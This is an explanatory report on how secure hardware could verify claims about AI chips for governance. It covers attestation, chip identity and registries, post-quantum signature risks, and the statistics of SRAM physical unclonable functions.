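# Secure hardware for AI governance: what trusted execution environments, hardware security modules, secure elements, physical unclonable functions and security coprocessors can and cannot guarantee

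## What are these devices, and what would AI governance use them for?

Secure hardware is a loose term for electronic components that protect secret keys, identify a machine, or control and report on the software it loads. Bank cards, phones and cloud servers already contain them. AI governance is the field concerned with how companies and states could set and enforce rules on AI. Researchers in this field want to use the same components to check claims about AI chips, the processors (mostly data-centre GPUs) on which developers train and run AI models. Their proposals repeatedly feature five kinds: secure elements, physical unclonable functions (PUFs), hardware security modules (HSMs), trusted execution environments (TEEs) and security coprocessors.

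### The claims, and why a verifier cannot simply go and look

Suppose a company tells its regulator that a data centre holds 20,000 AI chips, that none of them has left the country, and that no training run there exceeded an agreed size. The company is the *prover*, which makes the claims, and the regulator is the *verifier*, which checks them. Under a treaty between states, each state would be both prover and verifier. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that a verifier might want the hardware to establish how much computation a training run used, how many chips worked together in one cluster, and where the chips are. They also discuss licensing, under which a chip would not work without a current permission.

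At present the verifier mostly relies on what the prover reports. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), but the regulator gets that figure from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical check on reported compute in EU, US or UK policy. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, to stop smuggling to China. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the Senate's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

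An inspector with full access could settle most of these claims, but would also learn the owner's secrets, including the training data, the code and the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). Even a data centre's location or capacity may reveal other strategic information, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Within one country, a cloud company that both the regulator and the developer trust could do the inspection, but Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that rival states could find such an intermediary.

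This is why a device that could do the go-between's job is attractive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious version, called flexHEG. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-protected enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second processor whose design anyone could audit. The guarantee processor would monitor the data entering and leaving the chip and release only a conclusion, for instance that a model's training stayed under some total, without giving the exact figure.

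One alternative to secure hardware is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier mathematically that a computation ran correctly while revealing nothing else about it. The verifier does not have to trust a chip maker, but producing the proof takes a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the two approaches and notes that TEEs are fast but require the verifier to trust both the vendor and the vendor's implementation. Much of the evidence can also come from outside the AI chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, one of which is features built into the chip. The other five are network taps, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

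### Why chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power ("compute") differs from the other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms, in ways that matter to a regulator. It is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas nobody can take back a model or dataset that others have copied, or an algorithm that someone has memorised. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and operations. It also comes from few firms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced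 in 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave ordinary computing alone.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, that some dangerous narrow models need little compute, and that a system for watching compute could threaten privacy or concentrate power. They also call compute "quantifiable", writing that it is easy to measure, report and verify. Measuring is easy for the owner, who has the machines, and reporting is a matter of paperwork, but Ansari found that verification was missing. Secure hardware is one attempt to provide it.

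However much these devices improve, a chip can return a signed report only if somebody knows to ask it for one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China; the rest belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Baker and colleagues distinguish two jobs: checking that declared uses of compute are what the prover claims, and checking that no undeclared uses exist. The second is the problem of *completeness*, the assurance that a declaration left out no relevant chips or workloads. Security hardware helps a good deal with declared uses. It can also help with completeness inside a known data centre, but it cannot find a data centre that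 nobody has declared. For a known data centre, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record hashes of all traffic in and out and later match them to the declared work.

### The cryptographic tools

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 384 bits in the case of the common function SHA-384. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Finding two files with the same 384-bit hash would take on the order of 2¹⁹² attempts, far more than any computer could make, so if two hashes match, the files match. The hash of a large, unpredictable file reveals nothing useful about its contents, although anyone who can guess the file can confirm the guess by hashing it.

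In this field, such a hash is called a *measurement*. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US standards institute NIST, uses the word for the hash of a program or configuration file, which the machine computes before the program runs. The term is slightly misleading, because it has nothing to do with how fast a chip runs or how much work it does.

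A *public-key signature* uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key *sk* secret and shares the public key *pk*. The signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for a message *m*, and anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. Producing an *s* that passes without *sk* is infeasible as long as the signature scheme is secure. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. It does not show that the message is true or, if the key has leaked, which holder signed it.

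How would a verifier know that a given public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program on somebody's laptop? Through a *certificate*, a signed statement that ties a public key to a name or a device. The manufacturer holds a root key and uses it to sign a certificate for a lower key, which signs a certificate for the next, and so on down to the individual chip. This is a *certificate chain*. The verifier stores the manufacturer's root public key and checks the signatures link by link. On BlueField-3, an Nvidia networking processor, the private key that goes with the last certificate in the chain signs the device's measurements, and two of the certificates carry SHA-384 hashes of its firmware, as NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes. (Firmware is the low-level code that operates a device.)

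A *nonce* is a random number used only once. The verifier sends it, and the prover's device has to include it in the signed reply, which shows that the device signed after the verifier asked. Without a nonce, an owner could save a good report on Monday, change the software on Tuesday, and keep sending Monday's report.

Each of these checks relies on an earlier one, back to the *root of trust*, which NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In a chip, this is typically a small piece of code in read-only memory together with a key. Nothing beneath it can measure it, so the verifier has only somebody's assurance, usually the manufacturer's, that it behaves correctly. Bartock and colleagues advise keeping it as small as possible. They also note that making the root of trust unalterable makes it impossible to repair.

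The machine starts up in stages, beginning from the root of trust. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. It can record the hash for a later report, which is measurement, or it can check the manufacturer's signature on the next stage and refuse to continue if the signature is bad, which is *secure boot*. Petrie and Aarne add rollback protection, which makes the chip reject firmware older than a version number in its secure memory. Without it, an owner who wanted to get round a rule could reinstall old firmware with a known hole, because its signature is still valid. Secure boot keeps unapproved firmware off the chip, but a remote verifier still needs the measurement to know which approved version loaded.

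### One attestation from challenge to reply

*Attestation* combines these tools. It is a device's signed report of its identity and the software it loaded. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out the general scheme in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In its simplest form, attestation works as follows.

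1. The verifier generates a fresh nonce and sends it to the machine that houses the chip.
2. The chip gathers the measurements from its start-up, adds the nonce, and signs the whole with its private attestation key.
3. The host machine sends back the signed report and the chip's certificate chain. A dishonest host can withhold the report, but if it alters the report the signature fails.
4. The verifier follows the chain up to the manufacturer's root key, which it already holds, and checks that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
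5. Using the public key in the chip's certificate, the verifier checks the signature on the report. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes of the software versions it is prepared to accept.
7. The verifier decides what to do. It may accept the machine, demand an update, or cut off access.

Birkholz and colleagues divide the checking between a verifier, which appraises the report, and a "relying party", which acts on the appraisal. A regulator could do both jobs or rely on somebody else's appraisal. They also distinguish trust from trustworthiness. The report is evidence of how trustworthy a machine is, but whether to trust the machine is still a choice.

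Nvidia already offers this exchange for its GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, a software kit collects the evidence, one Nvidia service supplies signed "golden" measurements as reference values, and another compares the two and returns a signed verdict. Customers can also run the comparison themselves. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the result's entries, including whether the nonce matched and whether the measurements agreed with the reference values. Nvidia therefore makes the chip, publishes the reference values and, if the customer chooses, also checks the evidence against them. On servers that combine an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU, Intel describes two independent verifiers, its own service and Nvidia's. This adds little independent checking of the GPU, because Nvidia's service checks it against Nvidia's reference values.

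At the end of the exchange, the verifier has what NVIDIA describes as proof that the GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. This is useful, but much less than the company in the opening example claimed, because the exchange doesn't count operations or locate the building. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older, for example from the last start-up, and that the machine's state may change immediately after it signs.

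### The five devices

Each device bears on a different question that a verifier might ask.

- Which chip is this? A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that stores a key and signs with it, so that a machine can show an identity somebody issued to it, much as a traveller shows a passport.
- Is this the same piece of silicon as before? A PUF is a circuit or object whose random manufacturing variation gives it a response that is hard to copy, which is why people compare it to a fingerprint.
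- Who has to agree before anyone can use this key? An HSM is a hardened device that holds an institution's most important keys and uses them only under set rules, like a safe with several locks.
- What software did this machine load, and can its operator see inside? A TEE is an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the operator and can attest to what it loaded, something like a sealed room with a label on the door.
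- What is the main processor doing, and should it be allowed to continue? A security coprocessor is a separate processor that checks, measures or restricts the main one, in the manner of an inspector who lives on the site.

These names are best read as descriptions of functions, which real products combine freely. A TEE needs a root of trust for its attestations to be meaningful, and an HSM may contain a PUF that it uses to derive its internal keys. Bartock and colleagues class the trusted platform module, a component that stores keys and measurements in ordinary computers, as a special type of HSM, but it is also a security coprocessor because it records what a computer loads.

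Human comparisons help only to the extent that they match the device on who vouches, what is checked and what follows a breach. Birkholz and colleagues model one form of attestation on the background check, in which a charity asks an outside body, such as the police, about a would-be volunteer. The police vouch for the volunteer after checking the name against their records, and a volunteer who lied loses the place and may face a court. With a chip, the manufacturer vouches for the key, the verifier checks a signature and some hashes, and a machine that fails loses access. The two match reasonably well until someone steals the key. The thief can then forge reports that pass these checks, the verifier has no applicant to question, and the forgeries keep working until a person discovers the theft and revokes the certificate. Any punishment has to come from people and institutions outside the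 device.

### When the owner is the one to guard against

Most commercial security protects an owner from outsiders such as thieves and malware. AI governance often needs security that protects a distant verifier from the owner, who has physical possession of the chip and may have a strong incentive to cheat. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the governance mechanism, including a company that merely wants to avoid a regulation.

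The idea has commercial precedents. CNAS mentions that iPhones block unauthorised apps and that some multiplayer games use a trusted platform module to stop players from cheating. Birkholz and colleagues observe that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract its attestation keys, since the owner could then forge reports. A cheating gamer has few resources for such an attack, but a large AI company or a state could have a well-equipped laboratory work on the chips for a long time. CNAS warns that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Birkholz and colleagues note that one may reasonably trust a device on one's own premises and distrust the same device on someone else's. Nearly every chip of interest to a regulator or a rival state is on someone else's premises.

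The level of protection needed depends on the claim being made. Petrie and Aarne argue that a *tamper-evident* enclosure, which shows if somebody has opened it, is enough for claims about past use, provided that tampering with many devices could not go unnoticed. Promises about future use need more protection, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the enclosure and keep using the chip. For these, they want a *tamper-responding* enclosure, which would permanently disable the chip before an attacker got past the controls or reached the keys.

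Experts disagree on whether anyone can build this to a standard that rival states would accept. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for reaching production at scale that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to outright impossibility. The owner of the machines also worries that the component, which it must not be able to alter, might contain a hidden channel for spying or remote control. Petrie and Aarne therefore require the system to be designed so that third parties can check it themselves.

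## How does a chip prove an identity it was given? Secure elements

A secure element, such as the chip in a SIM card or a modern bank card, does little except store a private key and sign with it. When a verifier sends a challenge and gets back a valid signature, the signature identifies the key that was used, but it identifies the device only if the key exists nowhere else. Most of the engineering in a secure element is meant to ensure this.

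### Inside the element

A secure element stores the private key in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. One circuit computes signatures, and a small processor takes commands from outside. It accepts a command to sign a message but has no command to output the private key. Sensors detect signs of an attack, such as an abnormal voltage or light reaching silicon that the package should keep dark. The element can then shut down or erase the key.

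A random number generator turns electrical noise into unpredictable numbers, which the element needs for making keys and, in many schemes, for every signature. One such scheme is ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method that appears in a sample certificate in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. To sign a message whose hash is *z*, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k*, derives a public number *r* from it, and computes *s* = (*z* + *r*·*sk*)/*k*, where *sk* is the private key and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). If a faulty generator produces the same *k* for two different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can calculate

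*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂), and then *sk* = (*s*₁·*k* − *z*₁)/*r*.

The attacker now has the key without having touched the chip. A laptop with a copy of the key gives the same answers as the element, so no one can tell from a signature which of them produced it. This is why the designers want the key to always stay inside the element.

Keys can also leak through software bugs and badly designed protocols. The hardware blog bunniestudios describes these as the common routes, and attackers can often exploit them remotely. Flaws in the hardware's logic are rarer. In one example, outsiders cannot read an encryption key but can overwrite it one byte at a time. An attacker has the chip encrypt a known text, then overwrites the key's first byte with each of the 256 possible values in turn, encrypting the text again each time, until the output matches the first result. The matching value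 is the original byte. Repeating this for every byte recovers a 16-byte key in at most 4,096 tries, whereas guessing the whole key at once could take 2¹²⁸.

Direct readout, in which someone opens the chip and physically inspects the stored key, is at the bottom of the blog's ranking. The only real defence is to erase the key when the sensors detect tampering. Thieves trying to steal from bank accounts usually have easier options, but the owner of an AI chip can work on it undisturbed for months.

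### From the factory to revocation

An identity begins when the chip gets its key. The element may generate the key itself and output only the public half. Alternatively, a machine at the factory generates the key and burns it into the chip's fuses, tiny links that a current can break once and nobody can easily restore. For a verifier, the first method is better. With the second, the private key has existed outside the chip, and the verifier has to trust that the factory kept no copy. (A chip can also derive a key from its own physical irregularities, as PUFs do.)

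The manufacturer then issues a certificate for the public key. For the trusted platform module in its network switches, Nvidia describes a root authority, a second-level authority at its headquarters, and third-level authorities that certify the individual devices at the manufacturing facilities. These layers limit the damage if someone steals a factory-level key. The thief can certify fake devices, but Nvidia can revoke that factory's authority and keep the root. The genuine devices certified by that authority will then need new certificates. The factory also has to record correctly which public key came from which chip, because no later check would catch a mistake.

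Once in use, the chip answers each challenge with a new signature. According to Nvidia, the hardware root of trust on its BlueField-3 generates new certificates containing the firmware hashes at each start-up and keeps them in memory that loses its contents without power.

The last stage is revocation. If a key leaks, the maker marks its certificate as revoked, and verifiers that check the maker's online service know to reject it. Nvidia lists a certificate's expiry date, its status and the reason for any revocation among the fields in its GPU check results. Even a GPU verifier that runs locally gets the revocation status from Nvidia, as Intel notes about its own verifier.

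Revocation also depends on someone noticing the leak. A thief who copies a key leaves the original chip working normally, so the owner has no missing chip to report, and an owner who copied the key on purpose won't report it. A revoked chip can still compute, but it can no longer convince verifiers who check for revocation.

### Why a serial number is not enough

Chips usually also have a simpler identity, the electronic chip ID (ECID). *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, describes it as a number that the factory burns into fuses while testing the wafer, before cutting out and packaging the chips. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board with a standard adapter, without opening the package.

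The ECID is hard to change. An attacker could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but writing a chosen number would mean opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam. A laboratory should in principle be able to detect the chemical residues of this work, though nacicankaya found no published demonstration for this purpose.

The ECID never changes, so once the owner has read it, any computer can send it to a distant verifier. A chip that holds a secret key can instead compute a response to a fresh nonce, so replaying an old response fails. Even an on-site inspector has to be sure that the test pins lead to the real chip, because a cheap microcontroller behind the same pins could return the expected ECID. The ECID is useful for tracing a chip to its production run, and a certificate containing both the ECID and the public key would connect that history to a key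 the chip can prove it holds.

### In the AI chip or beside it

AI hardware can hold its identity key in the AI chip, as Nvidia's Hopper GPUs do, or in a separate component. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a device identity key in the GPU's fuses, with a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root and an online revocation check for each. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that this mechanism needs data-centre hardware, so it does not work with consumer cards. It also requires trust in the vendor's keys and does not show where the machine is.

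A separate secure element could sit on the circuit board, in the server, or in the network equipment that connects servers. O'Gara and colleagues list network cards and switches as possible places for governance mechanisms. Nvidia already puts external root-of-trust chips on some equipment, though it accepts only certificates that lead back to its own root (NVIDIA, 2025). A separate element is easier to add to an existing design, and a company other than the chipmaker could make it.

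A secure element by itself proves only that it is present. Suppose a regulator registers a server by the secure element on its circuit board. The owner could sell the GPUs and keep the board plugged in, and the element would still answer every challenge correctly. To prevent this, the maker has to bind the element to the GPUs.

1. At the factory, the maker stores the AI chip's public key in the element and the element's public key in the AI chip.
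2. The verifier sends a nonce to the element, which forwards it to the AI chip.
3. The AI chip signs the nonce with its own private key.
4. The element checks this signature, then signs the nonce and the chip's reply together and returns them.

The verifier now knows that both keys took part. But step 3 requires the AI chip to have a secret of its own, and a commenter under the bunniestudios post says that the processor connected to a secure element generally doesn't have one. A separate element therefore cannot fully make up for an AI chip's lack of identity. It can better protect the key used to communicate with outside parties, and it can add a signature from a second manufacturer.

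If only keys bind the secure element to the GPU, the owner could also keep the two parts in different countries and connect them over a network. Preventing this requires a strict time limit on the chip's reply or an enclosure that holds both parts, as in the flexHEG proposal. If the AI chip runs without its element, an owner who no longer wants to be identified can unplug the element.

### How far the passport comparison goes

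A chip maker vouches for a public key much as a passport office vouches for a person it has identified. A border guard who has never met the traveller relies on the office's word. Like a passport, the maker's certificate establishes the holder's identity but not what the holder has been doing. The maker can revoke a certificate, as the office can cancel a lost passport.

The passport comparison fits less well when a secure element is lent. A passport has a photograph, so a borrower needs to look like the holder. A separate secure element has no photograph, so its binding to the AI chip has to tie it to the right chip instead. The owner can also lend the element without moving it, by letting a machine elsewhere send it messages to sign. Copying the key is worse than lending the element, because the copy is identical to the original, while a forged passport usually differs from the real one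 in some detail.

Passports also expire, and their holders replace them with new ones that have up-to-date security features. A key stored in a chip's fuses has no scheduled replacement, so it may still be in use long after its protection has become obsolete. The owner would have to send the chip in to replace the key, and may prefer to keep the old one.

### What a registry would add

A chip's identity is of limited use to a verifier who doesn't know which identities should exist. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that US officials and exporters have no reliable way to know who holds AI chips after export. It cites a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

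A chip registry would list each chip's ID and public key with its current owner and declared site. With one, inspectors in the Malaysian case could have returned to check whether the same 2,400 chips were still there. A remote challenge would not have been enough, because the chips could have answered it from China. If some had later turned up elsewhere, the registry would have shown who last had custody. It could also reveal the same identity in use at two sites, one of the few visible signs of a copied key.

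A rival state may distrust whoever compiles the list. nacicankaya proposes starting from the production records of the chip manufacturer TSMC and using a *Merkle tree* to detect later tampering. TSMC would hash each chip's record, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single hash remained, and publish that hash. If a record were changed, the recomputed hash would no longer match the published one. To prove later that one chip was on a list of 20 million, TSMC would need to reveal only that chip's record and 25 other hashes, one for each level of the tree. Each record should include a random number, because chip IDs follow a pattern and an outsider could otherwise guess other chips' records and check the guesses against the revealed hashes.

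This would cost very little, and it is better done early, because a list that TSMC fixed before a dispute is more believable than one produced during it. The list would preserve whatever was in the records, including any omissions. The idea that TSMC keeps such records is nacicankaya's inference, though a plausible one. The list would leave out chips from other factories, and it would need information from later stages of production, since not every piece of silicon on a wafer becomes a working AI chip.

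For tracking chips after they leave the factory, nacicankaya cites a scheme by Zhang and Guin (2019) in which each company in the supply chain signs the chip's ID when it passes the chip on. With both kinds of record, a verifier could compare the compute it has located with the total in existence, and see which company last signed for the missing chips. The verifier would still have to find them, so the registry solves only part of the completeness problem.

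### When the algorithm ages before the chip

A signature scheme is secure as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. If somebody finds a way, the sensors and shielding around the private key become irrelevant, because the attacker can start from the certificate, which the device sends to every verifier. Depending on which key used the broken scheme, the attacker could

- answer challenges as if they were the chip, from the device key;
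- certify chips that do not exist, from the maker's certificate keys; or
- write firmware that the chip accepts as the maker's own, from the firmware-signing key.

The firmware check is the hardest to repair because it begins in read-only memory, where a software update cannot replace a broken algorithm. Ounsworth (2025) suggested the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for this problem in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a post to a NIST discussion forum. The name is an analogy with spies who record encrypted messages now to decrypt them later.

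Until recently, the main reason to worry was that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures such as ECDSA. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave another reason to worry when they jointly announced that each company, while testing its own unreleased models, had found flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

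On 2 December, three US agencies said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move at once. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and about algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to name the algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether the signatures on AI chips are affected.

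The NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust in particular may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and it tells organisations to plan for replacing hardware where necessary (*NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, Design And Reuse). Keenan Skelly, a security executive quoted in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), thought the alarm was overdone but agreed that when equipment has factory-set cryptography, "You replace it".

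For AI chips already sold, only some of the cryptography can be updated. Verifiers can install a new root key in their own software, and the maker can reissue certificates under it. If the chip's firmware has room for a new algorithm, the chip can generate a post-quantum key and sign the new public key with its old key. It has to do this while the old algorithm is still safe, because a forger could produce the same signature once the algorithm is broken. After that, someone trustworthy would have to enrol each chip in person. None of these changes fixes an old signature check in read-only memory, so a chip could still accept forged firmware and expose its new key. An early registry that lists the genuine public keys under a published hash would help with one part of the problem, because a forged certificate for an invented chip would not match any entry.

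The new algorithms also need more memory, which a small secure element may not have. At the highest security level of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, a signature takes 4,627 bytes, against 96 for 384-bit ECDSA. In a presentation, the NSA recommends LMS and XMSS for firmware, two schemes that rely only on hash functions. Each private key can make only a limited number of signatures, and the signer must never reuse any of the key's one-time components. A manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year can manage these limits, but they are awkward for a chip that has to answer challenges throughout its life.

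There is some doubt about the replacements too. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA. It found no practical break, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Chip designers still have a reason to leave room to change the algorithm again.

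Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, but this rule doesn't apply to ordinary commercial data centres. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, relays a finding by MITRE, a US research organisation, that post-quantum key exchange is already shipping while post-quantum signatures lag behind. This lag matters because a chip proves its identity with signatures, whereas key exchange protects the secrecy of a connection. According to the NSA presentation, the lead time for changing a hardware root of trust can easily be a decade for many systems.

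## Can a chip be recognised by its manufacturing irregularities? Physical unclonable functions

A secure element keeps its key in permanent storage, so an attacker who opens the chip can search for the key even with the power off. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing a key by deriving the chip's identity afresh from small irregularities in its silicon, which no factory can control or deliberately reproduce. Rührmair's *Disorder-Based Security Hardware* compares this to a sheet of paper, which nobody could duplicate even if they knew the position of every fibre. However, a digital reading of the irregularities is a string of bits, which anyone can copy. PUF designs differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

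### The pattern in freshly powered memory

SRAM is the fast memory found inside most processors. Each cell stores one bit in a pair of inverters (circuits that output the opposite of their input), connected in a loop so that each keeps the other's output stable. When the power comes on, the cell settles as 0 or 1. The two inverters have the same design, but their transistors switch on at slightly different voltages, so most cells tend to settle on the same value each time. In a cell where the two inverters are almost perfectly balanced, electrical noise determines the value.

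Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, switched 16 Arduino boards on and off about ten times a minute for two years. At the start, around 86% of the memory cells gave the same value in 1,000 consecutive readings. Two readings of the same chip differed in about 2.5% of their bits, while readings of two different chips differed in about 47%. The 47% would be 50% if cells favoured 0 and 1 equally, but on these boards about 63% of cells started as 1.

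The pattern appears only after the memory has lost power completely. According to *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary reset often leaves the SRAM powered, so the old data remain. The firmware therefore reads the pattern early in a full start-up, then overwrites it so that later programs cannot read it.

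### Telling two chips apart with 128 bits

Suppose the factory reads 128 cells of a chip and records the result, a step called *enrolment*. A verifier later reads the same cells and counts the bits that differ from the record, a number called the *Hamming distance*. If 5% of bits change between readings of one chip, the expected distance is 128 × 0.05 = 6.4 bits. An unrelated chip matches the record at about half the positions by chance, so its distance is about 64 bits. The verifier could accept any chip that differs in at most 25 bits.

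If the bits vary independently, the distance has a standard deviation of √(128 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.5 bits for the right chip and √(128 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7 bits for a wrong one. The threshold of 25 is about seven standard deviations from each average. By the binomial formula, the verifier would reject the right chip about once in a billion readings and accept a given wrong chip with a probability of about one in a trillion.

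Wang and colleagues measured a difference of 47% between real chips, which raises the chance of a false match to roughly one in nine billion. Heat also reduces the margin, because it makes a chip's readings differ more from its own reference. Zeinzinger and colleagues tested 14 boards each of two closely related microcontrollers against references taken at 25 °C. On the worse model, the average difference rose from 4.2% at 25 °C (about 5 of 128 bits) to 7.7% at 50 °C (about 10 bits), and the worst reading reached 11.4% (about 15 bits). The effect depends on the gap between the temperature at enrolment and the temperature at the later reading.

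At an error rate of 11.4%, the threshold of 25 would reject the right chip about once in 400 readings. Raising the threshold to 32 cuts this to about once in 200,000, but false matches rise from one in a trillion to about one in 150 million, even if chips differ from each other by the ideal 50%. Reading more cells is better because it reduces both kinds of error.

Ageing did less damage in the two-year test. The average difference from a chip's first reading grew from 2.49% to 2.97%, well under one extra bit in 128, and the difference between chips hardly changed. A cell has one of its transistors switched on whichever value it holds, and the strain gradually raises the voltage that transistor needs to switch on. A cell that stays in its preferred state therefore becomes less biased towards it. But Wang and colleagues kept their small 5-volt microcontrollers at room temperature. A data-centre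 GPU has far smaller transistors and runs hot for years, so its maker would have to repeat the measurement.

### From a noisy reading to an exact key

A threshold is enough to compare two readings, but every bit of a cryptographic key must be correct. At a 5% error rate, the chance that all 128 bits repeat is 0.95¹²⁸, or about one in 700. Designers solve this with a *fuzzy extractor*, a procedure that corrects the errors and then condenses the result into a key. It relies on an error-correcting code, which is a set of bit strings (codewords) that differ enough from one another that a codeword with a few errors is still closest to the original. In the formulas below, ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

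1. At enrolment, the chip reads its cells, giving *r*, and picks a random codeword *c*.
2. It stores the *helper data* *h* = *r* ⊕ *c* in ordinary memory. It hashes *r* to obtain the key and then erases *r*, *c* and the key.
3. At a later start-up, the chip reads *r′* = *r* ⊕ *e*, where *e* has a 1 for each bit that changed. It computes *r′* ⊕ *h*, which equals *c* ⊕ *e*.
4. If few enough bits changed, the closest codeword is *c*. The chip recovers *r* = *c* ⊕ *h* and hashes it to get the same key as before.

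The simplest code repeats each bit, say eleven times, and takes a majority vote. With 5% errors, a vote goes wrong only if at least six of the eleven cells change, which happens about six times in a million. For 128 groups, this uses 1,408 cells, and fewer than one start-up in 1,000 fails. Other codes are more efficient, and Wang and colleagues note that designers can correct error rates of up to 25%. Designers can also keep only the steadiest cells at enrolment. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) does this, so a very light code is enough, but it uses more memory.

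Anyone may read the helper data, so it must not reveal too much of the secret. In the repetition example, it reveals which cells in a group agree, leaving only one unknown bit per group. If most cells favour 1, an attacker can often guess that bit too. On Wang's boards, each cell provided only about 0.65 bits of unpredictability, so 128 cells provided about 83 bits. Designers therefore start with more cells than the key has bits and use the final hash to condense the cells' values into the key.

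To a remote verifier, a key derived from a physical unclonable function looks like any other key, and it also needs a certificate. Its advantage is that the chip contains no key to find while the power is off. Once the chip has derived the key, faulty software can leak it as easily as any other key.

### Many challenges instead of one key

An SRAM PUF is a *weak* PUF, which means it has very few possible challenges, often only one. According to *Synthesis of a Semiconducting 2D Material for Novel Strong PUFs* (2023), the response therefore has to stay secret even from somebody who holds the device. A *strong* PUF has so many challenges that nobody could record all the responses. The terms describe only the number of challenges, and a weak PUF can be safer than a strong one. With a strong PUF, the verifier records a selection of challenges and responses at enrolment and later uses each challenge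 only once, like a nonce.

The best-known electronic strong PUF is the arbiter PUF. In *Pervasive, Dynamic Authentication of Physical Items*, Yu and Devadas describe it as a race between two signals. The signals pass through 64 stages, and at each stage one bit of the challenge determines whether they continue on their own paths or swap. The paths have the same design, but manufacturing variation makes some of them slightly slower. A circuit at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. Temperature and voltage affect both signals about equally, so most of their influence cancels out.

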